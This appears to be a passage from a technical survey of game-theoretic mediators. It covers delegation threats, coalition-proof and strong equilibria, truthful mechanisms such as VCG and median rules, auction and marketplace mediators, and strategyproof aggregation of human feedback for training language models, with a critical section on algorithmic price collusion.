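The improvement in participation depends on a harsh threat. The plans for when an agent is absent affect only the part of the training objective that measures what that agent could gain by opting out, so the mechanism learns to punish it as much as possible. Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that the other agents might not want to carry out the punishment, because it may hurt them too. They consider the threat reasonable because the agents' plans exist as code that would be hard to change at short notice.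 Their design also covers only one absent agent at a time, so it doesn't specify what should happen when several of the 30 drivers stay out.

A mediator can also discourage selfishness by withholding a privilege instead of a contribution. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the mediator records each agent's rewards and uses them to decide who leads by moving first. Agents that led fairly can earn the lead again, which gives them a selfish reason to share. This works only where moving first is an advantage and agents cannot take the lead without the mediator's permission.

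## Groups that leave together

A mediator may lose several principals at once even if none of them could profit by staying out alone. In the restaurant example, each of the 40 diners expects 0.9 from delegating, and if anyone stays out, the mediator plans for about 25 at the first restaurant and 15 at the second. Suppose the mediator announces in advance which 25 would go to the first restaurant. None of them gains by leaving alone.

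But all 25 can leave together. The mediator then sends the remaining 15 to the second restaurant, and the group can send 20 of its members to the first and five to the second. The group's total is 20 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 24, so if the members draw lots, each expects 0.96.

The mediator can prevent this by making its response depend less on who has left. If it sends nine of the remaining 15 diners to the first restaurant and six to the second, the group that left finds 11 free seats at the first and 14 at the second. The group's best total falls to 22.2, or about 0.89 each, which is less than the 0.9 each would get by delegating.

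The group's members also have conflicting interests, because each of the five who lose the draw would rather try the first restaurant anyway. The group can stay together only if its members can bind themselves, for example by delegating to a rival mediator.

### Strong equilibrium

In 1959 Robert Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a combination of actions in which no group can make all its members better off by changing their actions together while everyone else's stay the same. In symbols, a is a strong equilibrium if there is no group S with joint actions b_S such that uᵢ(b_S, a₋S) > uᵢ(a) for every i in S. A group may have only one member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

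Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a strong equilibrium, because both principals can switch to cooperation together and raise their payoffs from 1 to 2. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, so the game has no strong equilibrium.

A strong mediated equilibrium is a mediator's rule under which full delegation is a strong equilibrium of the mediated game. The rule of cooperating only when both principals delegate meets this condition. Neither principal gains by leaving alone, and if both leave, they cannot both get more than the 2 each gets by delegating, because no outcome has a total above 4. The outcome in which nobody delegates is not a strong equilibrium, since both principals gain by switching to delegation together. Principals who can talk beforehand can therefore escape this bad equilibrium by agreeing to delegate.

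Aumann's test may be too strict, because it counts agreements that the group's own members would break. If two defectors promise each other to cooperate, each still gains by defecting. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) describes Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston's coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only group deviations that are themselves immune to further deviations. Mutual defection passes this weaker test. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) studies the similar semi-strong equilibrium, in which a group's new plan must itself be a Nash equilibrium. A designer who can add actions to the game can extend a protocol that withstands one deviator so that it withstands groups of any size in this sense. Neither weaker test guarantees stability against a group with a rival mediator, because that mediator can hold members to a plan they would otherwise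 abandon.

A stricter test, strong k-resilience, is appropriate when one party, such as a company that runs several AI agents, controls several principals. It rules out any deviation by up to k principals that benefits even one of them. Joint delegation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because someone who controlled both principals could make one cooperate and the other defect, raising the defector's payoff from 2 to 3.

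### Why symmetry helps

Tennenholtz reports two general results on symmetric games from joint work with Monderer. Both can be explained using a mediator that picks an arrangement with the highest possible total payoff, V, and assigns its roles at random. Each of the n delegators then expects V/n, so a group gains from leaving only if every member can expect more than V/n.

The first result concerns balanced games. The worth of a group is the highest total payoff that it can guarantee its members whatever everyone else does. The core is the set of ways to divide V that give every group at least its worth, and a game is balanced if at least one such division exists. In a symmetric game, all groups of the same size s have the same worth v(s), and the game is balanced exactly when

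v(s)/s ≤ V/n for every group size s

Every balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest social welfare. If a group of s players leaves, the mediator uses the remaining delegators to push the group's total as low as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, if both sides can randomise, the lowest total the delegators can hold the group to equals v(s), the highest total the group can guarantee. Since v(s) is at most s × V/n, at least one member gains nothing by leaving. Carrying out the threat may also hurt the remaining delegators.

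The public good game with three principals and a multiplier of 2 is balanced, because all three together can guarantee themselves 1 each, while a smaller group can guarantee its members at most 1/3 each. If the mediator contributes only when everyone delegates, no group gains by leaving.

The second result also applies to symmetric games that are not balanced, but it covers only groups of up to k principals. If k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides n, some mediated equilibrium maximizes social welfare and withstands every such group. Otherwise, an equilibrium like this is not guaranteed to exist.

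When s divides n, no group of s principals can guarantee its members more than V/n each on average. If such groups could, all n principals could split into groups of s with no one left over, and each group could use the strategy that provides this guarantee. Their combined payoff would then exceed V, which is impossible. The mediator can therefore use the same threat as in a balanced game.

This argument requires only that n be divisible by every number up to k. Twelve principals are therefore enough for groups of up to four, even though 12 is not divisible by 4!, which is 24. Tennenholtz's example is the Israeli parliament, which has 120 members. Since 120 is 5!, the theorem covers groups of up to five. The argument extends to groups of six because 120 is also divisible by 6.

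### A game in which two can always gain by leaving

When a group's size does not divide the number of principals, somebody is left over, and this can make every agreement unstable. Suppose three principals each name a sum between $0 and $6 in whole cents. If exactly one pair of sums adds up to $6, those two principals receive the sums they named. Otherwise nobody receives anything. This game is symmetric, but 2! does not divide the number of principals, which is 3.

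A mediator could pick two delegators at random, name $3 for each of them and name $0 for the third. Each delegator would then expect $2. But two principals can leave and name $2.50 and $3.50, or $2.51 and $3.49, and so on up to $3.50 and $2.50, which gives them 101 options. If the mediator sees only who has delegated, it can block them only by guessing one of their two amounts, which would create a second matching pair. Each guess blocks at most two of the 101 options, so under any public rule there is at least one option that the mediator blocks less than 2% of the time. If the two principals choose that option, each expects at least $2.45.

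Some pair gains by leaving, whatever division the mediator offers. The two principals with the smallest shares get at most $4 between them, and if they leave they can divide at least $2 more, again with enough options to avoid the mediator's guesses. The pair's own deal is no more stable, because the principal left out can offer one of them a larger share.

With a fourth principal, the two who stayed could make their own $6 deal. If any number of separate pairs could collect $6, the four principals could get at most $12 in total, or $3 each, and two of them could no longer both gain by leaving.

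### What the mediator can see

The mediator in this game fails because it must act without knowing the outsiders' sums. If it could see them first, it could copy one of them. When two principals leave and name $2.50 and $3.50, the mediator names $2.50 for the third, so two pairs add up to $6 and nobody is paid. When one principal leaves, the mediator names sums for the other two that match each other but not the outsider's. Principals who leave alone or in a pair then get nothing, and all three together cannot share more than $6. The equal division is therefore a strong mediated equilibrium when the mediator sees the outsiders' sums before acting.

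Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz introduced routing mediators, named after the routers that see messages passing through a communication network, to study differences in what mediators can observe. Their paper *Group Dominant Strategies* calls a mediator uninformed if it observes only who has delegated, and fully informed if it also observes every outsider's action. A booking platform that shows how many tables are taken, but not who took them, falls between the two. More information never makes a mediator less powerful, because its rule can ignore the extra information.

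The main positive result covers minimally fair games, in which all principals have the same options and those who choose the same action get the same payoff. The principals may still differ, for example by owning large or small computing jobs. The max-min fair outcome is the one that gives the worst-off principal the highest possible payoff. In every minimally fair game, a fully informed mediator can make this outcome stable against groups that leave together.

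This kind of stability does not guarantee the lowest total cost. In Davis and colleagues' example with two unequal jobs, the max-min fair outcome puts both jobs on the fast machine, which has a higher total cost than the planner's arrangement.

A fully informed mediator also has to act last. In the $6 game, if two outsiders could see the mediator's choice before naming their sums, they would avoid it and collect the money.

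### Which voting rules a mediator can support

The same distinction between guessing and seeing appears in voting. In *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, Peleg and Procaccia consider voters who can let a mediator cast their votes. If everyone delegates, the mediator votes truthfully; otherwise, it uses the votes it has to punish anyone who stays out. The others can usually deter a single voter by electing whatever that voter likes least, but a majority is much harder to deter.

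In one example, five voters choose among four candidates under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. Two voters rank *a* first, and the other three each have a different favourite among *b*, *c* and *d*, so *a* wins with two votes. Those three all rank *a* last. If they leave the mediator and vote together for *b*, then *b* wins by three votes to two, and the mediator cannot stop them.

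Peleg and Procaccia characterise the stable outcomes by the power of each group. A candidate is in the core if no group has both the power to force a result from some other set of candidates and a shared preference for every candidate in that set. The right definition of power depends on what the mediator sees:

- If the mediator sees the outsiders' votes, a group has the power to force a result only if it has votes that work whatever the others do.
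- If the mediator sees only who has left, it must fix its response in advance. It is then enough for the group to have a successful reply to each way the others might vote.

Under either definition, a mediator can make an outcome stable against every group exactly when that outcome is in the core. The two outsiders in the $6 game have the second kind of power but not the first.

Truthful voting is therefore stable only if the voting rule always picks a candidate from the core of the powers that the rule itself creates. Plurality does not do this, but some veto procedures do. Suppose one voter vetoes the candidate it ranks last of three, and a second voter then vetoes the lower-ranked of the remaining two. The first voter prefers b to a to c, and the second prefers a to b to c. If both vote truthfully, the first vetoes c, the second vetoes b, and a wins. The first voter could elect b by falsely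 ranking a last, because the second would then veto c. A mediator acting for the second voter can prevent this by ranking b last whenever the first voter does not delegate to it. Then b can never win, so the first voter can do no better than a, and vetoing a would elect c, the worst result for both.

In the general version, each candidate has a veto threshold of at least one voter, and the thresholds add up to one more than the number of voters. With five voters and four candidates, they add up to six, so no threshold can exceed three. The three voters who rank candidate a last in the plurality example could therefore always veto it.

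A more demanding goal is to make the stable outcomes exactly the desired ones. *Implementation by Mediated Equilibrium* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2007) fully characterises the social choice rules for which this is possible, and shows that a mediator can implement some important rules that strong equilibrium alone cannot.

### Group dominant strategies

Strong equilibrium still assumes that everyone outside the departing group keeps to the plan. In an equilibrium in group dominant strategies, no group can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together, whatever everyone else does. A principal could then delegate without predicting how others will behave or whom they will join.

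Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz remark that no interesting game has such an equilibrium without a mediator. With a mediator, joint delegation in the prisoner's dilemma is one, because the mediator punishes an outsider by defecting, which is also the delegator's best reply to whatever the outsider does. In general, the mediator must always choose a best reply for the delegators, so it cannot punish those who stay out in a way that hurts all the delegators. This protects delegators when others leave, but it rules out many threats the mediator could otherwise make.

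In Chicken, if one driver stays out and dares, the mediator must swerve on the other's behalf, because swerving yields 2 and daring yields 0. The driver who stayed out then gets 7. Full delegation would have to give each driver at least 7 to keep both in, but their highest possible total is 12. A fully informed mediator therefore cannot achieve an equilibrium in group dominant strategies in Chicken. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that the same problem rules out such an equilibrium in many zero-sum, job-scheduling and network-design games.

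An uninformed mediator is even more limited. In two-player games, it can succeed only if each player already has a weakly dominant action in the original game. A fully informed mediator that can also promise payments can achieve the max-min fair outcome of every minimally fair game in group dominant strategies, and it pays nothing when everyone delegates.

### Collusion against third parties

Stability among the principals is harmful when their gains come from people who have no move in the game. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are two sellers, and cooperating means charging a high price. A mediator raises the sellers' total payoff from 2 to 4. If customers pay 2 more and lose another 1 because some stop buying, they lose 3, and sellers and customers together are worse off by 1. A participation constraint does not protect the customers, because they have no decision to delegate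 to the mediator or withhold from it. A rule that withstands departures by individuals and groups also removes a traditional weakness of cartels, which is that members undercut each other.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) distinguishes a shared algorithm that serves as a hub for competitors from separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high without communicating. A shared mediator is a hub of this kind. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) discusses the US case against the software company RealPage, in which the Department of Justice alleged that landlords coordinated rents through software that pooled private data from competing landlords.

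*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) finds evidence of a similar effect among batteries that sell electricity. When different owners used the same provider's algorithm, the algorithm's bids for each battery took into account the effects on other batteries it served. Batteries with different owners received 83% of the benefit to other batteries that the bids took into account. A competition authority that measured concentration by ownership would treat those owners as independent competitors. The results are consistent with the algorithm turning shared information about scarcity into correlated bids, which can happen without any agreement among the owners.

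Collusion through a mediator can be hard to detect from prices alone. *Learning to Charge More* shows that high prices can persist without any punishment, so tests that look for retaliation may miss them. A mediator's threat would not appear in price data either, as long as everyone delegated, so a regulator would have to examine the mediator's rule.

Sellers may also be reluctant to give up control. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that could sustain collusion. Significantly more of them adopted it when they could override its recommendations than when they had to delegate every decision for the whole repeated game. A seller can also profit by refusing to adopt the algorithm and undercutting the sellers whose prices it keeps high. A mediator could deter this by cutting its delegators'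 prices whenever a seller stayed out, and customers would benefit from the lower prices.

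## Private preferences: truthful reports and safe entry

Most of the mediators described so far know what each outcome is worth to every principal. In practice a mediator often has to ask, and a principal may then misreport to get the outcome it prefers. Suppose a mediator chooses between options X and Y for two principals, and picks the option with the higher total reported value. The first principal values X at 3 and Y at 0, and the second values X at 0 and Y at 2. If both report honestly, the mediator picks X. If the second principal claims that Y is worth 4 to it, the mediator picks Y. The second principal gains 2, and social welfare falls from 3 to 2.

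### Charging for harm to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, removes this gain if the mediator can collect payments. The mediator still picks the option with the highest reported total, but it charges each principal i for the loss that i's report causes the others:

charge = (the most the others could get if i's report did not count) − (what the others get from the chosen option)

The mediator calculates both amounts from the other principals' reports. When both principals are honest, it picks X. Without the first principal, it would have picked Y, which is worth 2 to the second, so the first principal pays 2 and has a net gain of 1. The second pays nothing because its report does not change the choice. If the second principal instead claims that Y is worth 4, the mediator picks Y and charges it 3, the value that the first principal loses. The second principal then ends up with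 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 0 if it had been honest.

The same reasoning works for any number of principals and options. Principal i cannot affect the first amount in the formula. Apart from that constant, i's payoff is its own true value plus the others' reported total. The mediator maximises i's reported value plus the others' reported total, so if i reports honestly, the mediator maximises i's payoff. This is true whatever the others report, so truthfulness is a dominant strategy.

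However, the money has to leave the group. If the mediator passed the first principal's payment on to the second, the second could claim that Y was worth 2.9. The mediator would still pick X, and the second would collect 2.9 instead of 2. Because the payment goes elsewhere, the two principals together keep only 1 of the 3 that X produces. They would have kept 2 if the mediator had always picked Y without asking.

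VCG also fails when principals collude. Suppose a second and a third principal each value Y at 1 but claim 4. The mediator picks Y because its reported total is 8, against 3 for X. Neither pays anything, because Y would have won on the other's claim alone. Each gains 1, and social welfare falls from 3 to 2.

### Truthfulness without payments

Many mediators cannot charge anyone, and without payments a truthful rule can achieve little. Suppose a rule picks one option based on the principals' reported rankings, the principals may hold any ranking, and at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if no principal can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks one particular principal's favourite.

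Threatening principals who do not delegate does not solve this problem, because a principal who misreports has delegated, and the mediator cannot tell its report from an honest one. The theorem does not apply if any of its conditions fails. VCG avoids it by using payments. With only two options, the mediator can ask each principal which it prefers and toss a coin if they disagree. Nobody gains by lying, but in the example with X and Y the expected total is 2.5 instead of 3, because the result of the toss does not depend on how much each principal cares.

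A rule can also avoid the theorem's conclusion if the principals' preferences follow a known pattern. Suppose three people share an office, want it at 18, 19 and 26 degrees, and like it less the further the temperature is from their ideal. If the mediator sets the average, 21 degrees, the third person can get 26 by asking for 41. If it sets the median, 19 degrees, the third person can't make the office warmer by asking for a higher temperature, and asking for less than 19 would only make it colder. The median is truthful for preferences of this kind, but it too ignores how strongly each person feels.

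### When each side can walk away

Payments do not solve the problem if principals can walk away once they know their own preferences and nobody else covers a deficit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own value for the object. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No rule can then meet all four of these conditions:

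- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each side does best on average by reporting honestly if the other does.
- Whatever its own value, each side expects to do at least as well as by walking away.
- The payments balance without outside money.

VCG fails the last condition. If the seller values the object at 0.4 and the buyer at 0.7, the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller receives 0.7, so someone else has to supply the other 0.3. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average subsidy is 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that the best rule without a subsidy lets the two trade only if the buyer's value is at least 1/4 higher than the seller's. This rule captures 84% of the possible gain but blocks many worthwhile sales.

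A fixed price works if every possible buyer values the object more than every possible seller does. The theorem also assumes that anyone who walks away keeps what they have, which is not true under a harsh threat.

### Disclosing information on conditions

Another way to escape the theorem is to let principals prove what they would otherwise only report. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory. The territory is worth 1, and a war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 does not know which it faces. If it thinks the chance of a strong army is below 2/3, its best option is to offer Country 2 a share of 0.2. A strong Country 2 refuses, and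 the war leaves the two countries with a total of 0.8 instead of 1.

If Country 2 is strong, it could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, no more than Country 2 expects from the war, and attack the weak point as well. Country 2 therefore prefers to reveal nothing.

Country 2 can safely reveal everything if it admits inspectors only after Country 1 has bound itself to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 and Country 1 gets 0.3, each 0.1 more than it would get from fighting. A weak Country 2 would have an incentive to claim to be strong, to get 0.7 instead of 0.3, so the agreement would fail if it relied on unverified reports.

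DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this by extending Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices, so that each device also controls who learns its principal's private information. If all the principals choose the agreed devices, they reveal their information to each other and carry out the plan. If one chooses a different device, the others share information only among themselves and hold that principal to its minimax value. These devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each principal at least its payoff under this punishment, given what it knows about itself. The outcome no longer has to give principals a reason to report honestly, because false reports are impossible. For example, a buyer and seller who can prove that they value the good at 0.7 and 0.4 respectively can trade at 0.55.

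This result depends on strong assumptions. Principals can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. They must also be able to make their actions and disclosures depend on the others' devices, draw on a shared source of randomness, and settle on the same set of devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2022 that existing systems lacked such abilities. They also describe computer programs that recognise cooperative behaviour rather than one exact device, but these cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, so others can exploit them slightly. Evidence may be the hardest requirement to meet because, although inspectors can count tanks, a buyer has few ways to prove how much it wants something.

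Conditions on disclosure are unnecessary if the evidence reveals only what it is meant to prove. If Country 2 could prove its army's strength without revealing the weak point, it would do so whenever the army was strong, and Country 1 would infer from silence that the army was weak.

### How strong is the guarantee of participation?

A principal can compare joining with staying out at several moments. A guarantee that it will not lose by joining is stronger when the comparison comes later and assumes less about others. The weakest guarantee, called ex ante, is that a principal will not lose on average, judged before it knows its own preferences. Suppose the buyer and seller, with values between 0 and 1, use VCG and each pay a fee of 1/12, which together cover the average subsidy of 1/6. Each expects to gain 1/6 from the trade, or 1/12 after the fee. They trade whenever it is worthwhile, which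 shows that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to principals who commit this early.

Once the buyer knows its own value v, it expects v²/2 from the trade. This is less than the fee if v is below about 0.41, so a buyer with a low value would refuse to join. An interim guarantee rules this out by ensuring that every principal, knowing only its own preferences, expects to do at least as well on average by joining as by staying out. Both the theorem and DiGiovanni and Clifton's result use this kind of guarantee.

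A principal with an interim guarantee can still lose once everyone's preferences are known. Suppose a buyer who values an object at 0.8 pays 0.32 in advance and gets the object only if the seller values it less, which happens 80% of the time. The buyer's expected gain is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.32, but 20% of the time it pays 0.32 and gets nothing. An ex post guarantee rules out such losses for every combination of preferences, but only if the other principals behave as planned.

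The strongest guarantees hold whatever outsiders do. One kind ensures that a delegator's payoff never falls below zero, and the other ensures that it never falls below what the delegator would have got by acting for itself.

### Mediators that bid in auctions

In *Mediators in position auctions*, Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) design mediators for advertisers who bid for places beside search results. In their simplest example, two bidders compete for one place, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If both delegate, the mediator places a bid equal to the lower reported value for the bidder who reported the higher value, and half that amount for the other. If only one delegates, the mediator bids that bidder's reported value.

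Suppose the place is worth 10 to the first bidder and 6 to the second. If both delegate and report these values truthfully, the mediator bids 6 and 3, so the first bidder wins, pays 6 and gains 4. The payment of 6 is the VCG charge, because the first bidder deprives the second of a place worth 6. The mediator chooses bids so that the auction's own rules produce this payment, and it collects no money itself.

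Neither bidder can gain by lying to the mediator or bidding directly. A false report can change who wins, but not what the winner pays. If the first bidder bids directly, the mediator bids 6 for the second, so the first still pays at least 6 to win. If the second bids directly, it has to beat a bid of 10 for a place worth 6 to it. Honest delegation is therefore an ex post equilibrium, meaning that it is best for each bidder whatever the two values are, as long as the other delegates honestly.

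An honest delegator also cannot lose money, whatever an outsider bids, because the mediator never bids more than the place is worth to the delegator. Ashlagi and colleagues show that this protection needs a separate condition, because the equilibrium does not guarantee it. If the mediator bid twice a lone delegator's value, the same equilibrium would hold, but a first bidder who delegated alone could pay 20 for a place worth 10.

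Even with the guarantee, delegating can be worse than bidding directly. If the second bidder bids 6 without delegating, the mediator bids 10 for the first bidder, who wins and gains nothing. The first bidder would have gained 2 by bidding 8 directly.

Real search auctions sell several places. In a next-price auction, each winner pays the next bid below its own for each click, and Ashlagi and colleagues note that Google uses a slight variation of this auction. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks and the second brings 60, and three bidders value a click at 10, 6 and 2.

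| Bidder's value per click | Mediator's bid | Place | Price per click | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Just above 3.60 | Top | 3.60 | 640 |
| 6 | 3.60 | Second | 2.00 | 240 |
| 2 | 2.00 | None | – | 0 |

Without the top bidder, the second would get 40 more clicks worth 6 each, and the third would get 60 more worth 2 each. The top bidder's harm to them is therefore 240 + 120 = 360, or 3.60 for each of its 100 clicks. If anyone stays out, the mediator bids each delegator's full value. A top bidder who stayed out could pay 6 per click for the top place and gain 400, or pay 2 per click for the second place and gain 480. Both are less than the 640 it gains by delegating.

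Ashlagi and colleagues prove that a mediator of this kind exists for every next-price auction. They also show that such a mediator can be impossible when each winner pays its own bid and there is more than one place, unless earlier bids win ties. The seller may lose revenue. In the example it collects 480, but it would collect 720 if all three bid their full values directly. Ashlagi and colleagues suggest that satisfied advertisers may bring in more revenue in the long run.

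### Dominant individual rationality

*Making it Safe to Use Centralized Markets* (Roth and Shorrer, 2016) addresses the second kind of strong guarantee, that joining is no worse than acting for oneself. It starts with an adverse selection problem. Two players can cooperate, defect or stay at home, and each is almost certainly a good partner but may be a bad one. A good player who meets a bad one does best by staying at home. Suppose good players stay at home and only bad players delegate. A good player then expects any partner it finds through the mediator to be bad, so it stays at home too. No mediator can eliminate this equilibrium, even though two good players would both benefit from cooperating.

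Roth and Shorrer prove that this problem is general. For any game with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, adding a small chance of new types of player can create a very similar game in which no mediator can eliminate that equilibrium. They therefore ask for a mediator that is safe to join, instead of one that makes the good outcome the only equilibrium.

The published version, *Making marketplaces safe*, defines dominant individual rationality to mean that for every strategy available outside the marketplace, some strategy inside weakly dominates it. A principal who has already decided what to do alone can then find a way to do it through the marketplace that is never worse and sometimes better. The Pareto Mediator comes close to this for two principals, because delegating an action is never worse than taking it directly.

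The one-place auction mediator also meets the standard, but not through honest reports. A bidder who would have bid 8 directly can report a value of 8. If the other bidder stays out, the mediator bids 8, so nothing changes. If the other bidder also delegates, the same bidder wins as before, but if that is the one who reported 8, the price is the other's reported value instead of 8. Joining is therefore safe for a bidder who plans to bid 8, but if the place is worth 10 to that bidder, the safe report is false. The designer may have to choose between advising principals to be honest and promising that they will never regret joining.

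Roth and Shorrer's guarantee is also specific to each plan. They show that a stronger guarantee, with a single strategy inside the marketplace that is as good as every outside strategy at once, is often impossible, even approximately.

Roth and Shorrer apply the weaker guarantee to job markets in which a central system matches firms with workers. The system picks a stable matching, meaning that no firm and worker would both prefer each other to the partners they were given. Joining can still be risky, because popular firms and workers may fear that only unpopular ones take part. They remove most of the risk by letting workers who join also accept outside offers, so workers lose nothing by joining. A firm that would have approached a particular worker directly can join and list that worker first. If the worker would have accepted the direct offer, a stable matching will usually pair them.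 The firm's entry can occasionally set off a chain of displaced offers that brings the worker a better one, but this becomes very unlikely in large markets.

For large games in general, Roth and Shorrer use a threshold. Each delegator names a default action, and the mediator carries out these defaults unless enough principals join. A principal's own entry might reach the threshold and change everyone else's actions in a way that hurts that principal, so they make the threshold random. If the mediator draws it from 100 equally likely numbers after everyone has decided, one principal's entry can determine whether the threshold is reached at most 1% of the time. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss from this effect is at most 0.01.

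A random threshold works only if principals already want to join once enough others have, so it does not stop free-riding like that in the public good game.

### One assistant for several people

A single AI system that serves several people has to learn what each of them wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) models an assistant that infers this from people's behaviour and then tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. If people only had to state their preferences, they could sometimes gain by misreporting them, as Gibbard's theorem implies. The model avoids this by having people first do some work for themselves. They keep what they earn, and the assistant watches what they choose.

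People who misrepresent their preferences then lose some of their own earnings. Suppose someone could gain up to 2 by misleading the assistant, but loses 0.3 with each misleading choice. Lying may benefit them if they make only one choice before the assistant takes over, but not if they make ten, because they would lose 3. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism with enough of this initial work "collegial", and show that honest behaviour can be a dominant strategy even with no dictator and more than two possible outcomes. Posturing is easier under the Pareto Mediator, because delegators may never have to carry out the actions they declare. The drawback of a collegial mechanism is that people do work the assistant could have done for them.

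### Training one model on many people's preferences

Developers often train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which labellers compare pairs of answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The resulting model makes one set of choices for everybody. The labellers cannot opt out of its effects, but they can misreport their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller can gain by misreporting when a developer estimates each labeller's preferences and adds them up. In its example, answer A has half a unit of each of two features, and answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. One labeller cares only about the first feature and the other only about the second. With honest reports, the model gives A, which is worth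 1/2 to each labeller. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, the reported total is 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B. The model switches to B, so the first labeller gains 1/4 and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare.

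Requiring truthfulness can reduce welfare just as much. Treating the training problem as a vote and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with k labellers, any truthful method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Suppose ten labellers each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to all ten. If one labeller decides the answer alone, the total is 1, whereas the compromise yields 9. Choosing that labeller at random does not help, because every labeller's favourite yields the same total.

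Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' estimated weights on each feature, as in the office temperature example, and allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. This works if the model can adjust each feature independently. A labeller's potential gain from lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The welfare loss also disappears with enough labellers and comparisons, provided that the median weight approaches the average as the group grows. It would not do so if a minority held much stronger preferences than everyone else.

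Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that a random dictatorship, which answers each question as a randomly drawn person would, may lose less welfare in practice than its worst case suggests. A developer can usually build this rule into a single model that varies its answers. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only when the rule draws that person. They prove that in the worst case the rule captures an arbitrarily small share of the possible welfare gain over choosing answers at random. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

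They then tested the rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. The rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four datasets, because such lopsided disagreements did not arise. The results assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary training on pooled, anonymous comparisons can amount to a random dictatorship. This requires labellers who choose consistently, training questions that match those the model later faces, and a model that varies its answers in proportion to the labels. Under other conditions, labellers can gain by lying when a model is trained on the same data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that standard training can act like a Borda count, in which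 an answer earns a point from each labeller for every alternative it beats. Suppose three labellers rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 8 points to 7. If those two falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

A truthful rule does not guarantee that everyone benefits. Among the 2,387 people in the language-model dataset, some did worse under the random dictatorship than with random answers, as did some under ordinary training and under a model that maximised total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues can add a floor so that nobody does worse than with random answers, which resembles a participation constraint. The floor lowers average welfare, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduces everyone else's welfare. It also depends on reported preferences, and the researchers do not show that people would report these honestly.

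Honesty is easier to encourage when the developer can check reports later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a navigation service that asks drivers about congestion, later compares their answers with road sensor data, and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Drivers who want influence therefore do best to report what they believe. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver grows in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round approaches zero as T grows. If the service instead takes the median of the reports, the average loss does not approach zero, because the median never gives the most accurate driver full weight. Weighting by accuracy works for facts about traffic, but no sensor can check which of two routes a driver prefers.

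Payments are another option for such subjective reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists versions of VCG for training models and older schemes that can reward honest opinions when nobody can observe the truth directly.

### Several mediators for different groups

Each group may have its own mediator, which reports to a central system on the group's behalf. Even a mediator that serves its members faithfully may misreport to help them at the expense of other groups. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies this problem when the system chooses a point on a line, such as the site of a shared facility, and each person wants the point to be as close to them as possible.

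If the central system knew everyone's position, choosing the median would minimise the total distance. Suppose there are three groups of three people. In groups A and B, two people are at 0 and one is at 1. In group C, all three are at 1. The overall median is 1, because five of the nine people are there, and the total distance is 4. But A's mediator can falsely report that all three of its members are at 0. The median then moves to 0, which cuts the total distance for A's members from 2 to 1 and raises the total for all nine people from 4 to 5.

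No useful rule can make honesty a dominant strategy for both members and mediators. If a member falsely swaps two locations in its report, its mediator does best to swap them back, and if the mediator swaps them, the member does best to swap them too. Babaioff and colleagues therefore require only that honesty be best for members when their own mediator is honest, and for mediators when their members are honest.

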